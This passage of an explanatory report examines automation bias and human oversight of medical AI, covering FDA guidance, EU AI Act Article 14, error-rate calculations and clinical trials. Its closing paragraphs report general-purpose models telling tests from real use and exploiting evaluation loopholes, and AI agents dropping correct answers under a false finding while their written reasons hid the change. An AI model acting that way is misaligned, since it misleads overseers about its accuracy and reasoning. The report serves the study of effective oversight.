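| Software that gives one specific recommendation | Regulated as a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Regulated as a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some, such as a long-term risk of heart disease based on routine data |
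| Software for urgent decisions | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |
| What the FDA says increases automation bias | A single answer, and urgency | Urgency |

The change on single recommendations matters most for automation bias. The FDA now accepts, for example, a program that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that a clinician reviews and finalises the diagnosis. But the program determines whether the alternatives are improbable, and if it gets this wrong, the clinician sees one wrong diagnosis and no list that might remind her of the right one. The revision therefore relies more on her review when the program gives her the least help with it.

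To make review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm and which patients' data they used. That description can help a clinician decide whether the program suits her patients, but it does not show her which answers are wrong. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, which is more useful because she can check those data. If a program warns that it had no kidney test result, she knows to look one up before accepting a dose.

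### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits and notice unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to the risk of trusting a system's output too readily, which the article names as automation bias. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

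The EU AI Act requires a specific number of reviewers only for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for medical AI, although two radiologists have long read each mammogram in many European screening programmes.

The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself classes as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, which include medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade body, wanted the requirements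 folded into existing device law, but lawmakers kept both sets of rules. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says some purely ancillary AI features may fall outside the high-risk category if their failure would not endanger anyone.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Skitka's training, for example, did not reduce students' omission errors. Article 14 goes further than awareness by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not specify what share of errors they should catch. Regulators could ask makers to measure the share that people do catch, using deliberately planted errors, before selling a system.

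### The errors a reviewer lets through and the errors she adds

A review can fail in two ways. The clinician may accept a wrong output, or she may override a right one:

Uncaught errors = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician accepts, given that the AI is wrong)

New errors = P(AI right) × P(clinician overrides, given that the AI is right)

Here P is the probability of an event. For a yes-or-no question, the two results add up to the total error rate. With more than two possible answers, the total error rate can be higher than their sum, because a clinician may reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

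A clinician's review makes the AI's decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she adds. The PulmoFoundation trial, in which eight pathologists read lung slides alongside a model's diagnosis, gives enough detail to count both.

| | Wrong diagnoses in 5,264 readings |
|---|---|
| Pathologists alone | 883 (16.8%) |
| Model alone | 120 (2.3%) |
| Pathologists with the model | 438 (8.3%) |
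| – of which the model was also wrong | 94 |
| – of which the model was right | 344 |

Using the model halved the pathologists' error rate. But as a safeguard on the model, they corrected 26 of its 120 errors and introduced 344 new ones. This comparison with the model is probably too harsh on the pathologists, since the model had an advantage on slides from its own hospital.

The reviewing clinicians overrode 6.7% of the model's correct diagnoses and corrected 21.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The rates would change with a different model, but the difficulty would remain. A more accurate model leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses to override by mistake, so they have to be more selective about overriding it.

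### The break-even point in mammography

The same reasoning can show how much AI must help with some cancers to make up for the harm on others. Suppose a program marks 90 of every 100 cancers. In the Nottingham eye-tracking study, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. At those rates, readers would find 7.1 of the ten unmarked cancers alone and 3.9 with the AI, a loss of 3.2 cancers. To break even, they must find 3.2 more of the 90 marked ones:

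Break-even gain = (0.10 × 32 points) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 3.6 points

Their sensitivity on the marked cancers would therefore have to rise by about 3.6 percentage points, for example from 85% to 88.6%. The required rise depends heavily on how many cancers the AI marks.

| Share of cancers the AI marks | Gain needed on the marked cancers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
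| 65% (as in the Nottingham case set) | 17.2 points |

The 90% is an assumption, because the researchers chose the Nottingham cases so that the AI would often miss. The calculation also treats the median reader as the average, and it takes the 32-point fall from only ten readers and 14 cancers. It assumes the fall stays the same however good the AI is, though readers may rely more on a program that rarely misses. It also counts every cancer equally and ignores false alarms.

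Readers in routine screening may also have fewer detections to lose than those in the experiment, because they find a smaller share of the cancers that AI does not flag. In the Norwegian study of past examinations, 252 cancers did not receive the AI's highest score, and radiologists had found 69 of them (27%), compared with 71% in Nottingham. If a missing top score reduced detection as much as a missing mark did in Nottingham, readers would lose 45% of those 69, or about 31 cancers. They could make up for this by finding about a quarter of the 122 cancers that received the highest score but that radiologists had missed.

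MASAI suggests that a screening programme can reach the break-even point in practice, since women screened with AI had no more interval cancers than women screened without it.

### Why clinicians and AI miss the same cases

If a clinician and an AI made errors independently, using both would be a powerful safeguard. An AI that misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist who misses 20% would together miss only 2%, as long as someone followed up every suspicion from either.

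Clinicians and AI models tend to make errors on the same cases. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in 86 of the 120 readings in which the model was wrong, compared with about 20 expected if their errors were independent. These readings come from only 15 cases, so the ratio is imprecise, but mammography data show the same pattern. In the Norwegian study, the AI gave its highest score to nearly all the cancers that radiologists had found but to fewer than half of those they had missed.

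A reviewing clinician may miss the same cancers as the AI, partly because both usually examine the same image. A tumour hidden behind dense breast tissue is faint for both. A program that learns from clinicians' diagnoses may also learn some of their mistakes, because a cancer nobody diagnosed could enter its training data as a healthy case.

Automation bias adds to the overlap between the AI's misses and the clinician's. The Nottingham readers could have been a good safeguard against the AI's misses, but they were much less able to catch them when they could see that it had marked nothing. Hiding the AI's output, as in ScreenTrustCAD, prevents this influence, but it cannot help with a tumour that neither the clinician nor the AI can detect.

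A reviewer is most valuable when she has information the AI lacks. For example, a radiologist may know that the patient has a new lump, or a physician may remember that the patient often forgets to take her tablets.

### Whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently.

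The researchers compared the radiologists' judgements with those an ideal reader would reach by combining her own evidence with the AI's, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves.

A clinician who treats an AI's estimate as independent evidence when it isn't can become overconfident. Suppose a radiologist who started with no opinion sees a hazy patch and thinks there is a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the AI also estimates 70%. If the AI relied on the same patch, its estimate adds almost no new information, and she should stay near 70%. If she counts it as a second, independent opinion, she will move to about 84%, and if the patch is harmless, she will be more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

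*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not limited to medicine, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

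The result also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the PulmoFoundation trial and the experiment with veterinary radiologists, in which clinicians rejected much correct advice from more accurate programs. People who are better at a task than the AI are presumably also better at recognising its mistakes.

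The average loss is measured against whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. That is a demanding standard, because a hospital often does not know in advance which will do better. The combinations outperformed people working alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, which offers some encouragement to a hospital deciding whether to give its clinicians an AI program. The meta-analysis is more discouraging for a hospital that already has a program better than its clinicians and expects their review to make it safer. However, the experiments covered many fields, and few resembled a clinic where the reviewer can examine the patient or order another test.

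### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

If clinicians combine their judgement with an AI's poorly, a hospital could give each case to a clinician or the AI, but not both. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. A radiologist who never sees the AI's output cannot be misled by it, and she keeps practising reading scans unaided.

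The earlier example of confidence scores shows the potential gain. The program was right on 95% of the 700 X-rays where it was confident and 65% of the other 300, so it made 140 errors in 1,000. A radiologist who was right on 80% of all the X-rays would make 200 errors.

| Who reads | Errors per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 200 |
| AI alone | 140 |
| AI reads its 700 confident cases, radiologist is right on 80% of the other 300 | 95 |
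| The same, but radiologist is right on 70% of the other 300 | 125 |

The last row is more realistic, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the radiologist too. Dividing the cases still helps, but the advantage over the AI alone shrinks from 45 errors to 15.

The main objection is that nobody checks the cases the AI handles. If a new X-ray machine reduced the AI's accuracy on the confident cases from 95% to 80%, as in the earlier example, the AI would make 140 errors on them instead of 35. With the radiologist's 90 errors, the total would be 230, more than she would make by reading every case herself. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the AI's cases unaided, which would reveal such a decline but would take up some of the time saved.

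Dividing cases would also leave the radiologist with mostly difficult X-rays, which could tire her and would give her little practice at recognising ordinary ones. Knowing that the AI had passed a case to her might influence her judgement. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

Another reply is that hospitals could improve how clinicians and AI work together instead of dividing the work between them. Agarwal and colleagues' finding depends on how radiologists use AI now, and the second Pakistani trial suggests that physicians use advice better when they see how accurate it is likely to be. But clinicians have not yet shown that training or better displays can remove the mistakes that Agarwal's team found. The case for dividing work also rests mainly on calculations from experimental readings, not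 on results from hospitals that have tried it with patients.

Except for remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to review each output, so sampling the AI's decisions might count as effective oversight. But if an AI cleared a scan that no clinician had read, the patient might have only the hospital or the developer to sue.

### What the medical evidence can say about overseeing AI elsewhere

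Governments and companies also rely on people to supervise AI outside medicine. Bengio and colleagues treat over-reliance as a risk to human autonomy, which they class among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task). Clinical studies are useful evidence here because researchers can often establish the right answer and count how many errors a trained reviewer caught.

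Expertise and formal responsibility do not guarantee a good review. Its value depends on measurable conditions, such as how often the AI errs and how hard its output is to check. Human oversight can still help. Physicians in Bogun's study corrected about three-quarters of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and many patients avoided unnecessary treatment as a result.

The figures themselves do not apply to other uses. Most come from programs that answer a single question about an image or a short case, whereas a general-purpose system may write a long report or take a series of actions. That work should be harder to check, which would tend to increase automation bias, but the medical studies did not test this.

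General-purpose systems may also make different kinds of error. Bengio and colleagues call these systems' abilities "jagged" because the systems can succeed at difficult tasks and fail at some that seem simpler. A clinician could easily catch a simple mistake if she looked for it, so human and AI errors might overlap less than they do in mammography. But she may not look, because a system that has just solved a hard problem seems unlikely to fail at an easy one.

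A hospital can also estimate how often an image-reading program is wrong by running it on past cases, but this method may be less reliable for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues report that these models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, its supervisors will underestimate P(AI wrong) and check it too little.

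An AI reviewer used in place of a clinician can also be misled. Roy and colleagues gave AI agents a false finding after they had correctly answered a question about a medical image. The newest model gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding arrived as a statement attributed to a radiologist, but in only one of 13 when it came from a software tool. In their written reasons, the agents almost never mentioned that the finding conflicted with their first answer, and they usually cited the image as support for the new one. A person who read only those reasons would have had no sign that the answer had changed. The pilot used 20 images and models from one company, and it could not separate the effect of attributing the finding to a radiologist from the effect of how the finding was delivered.
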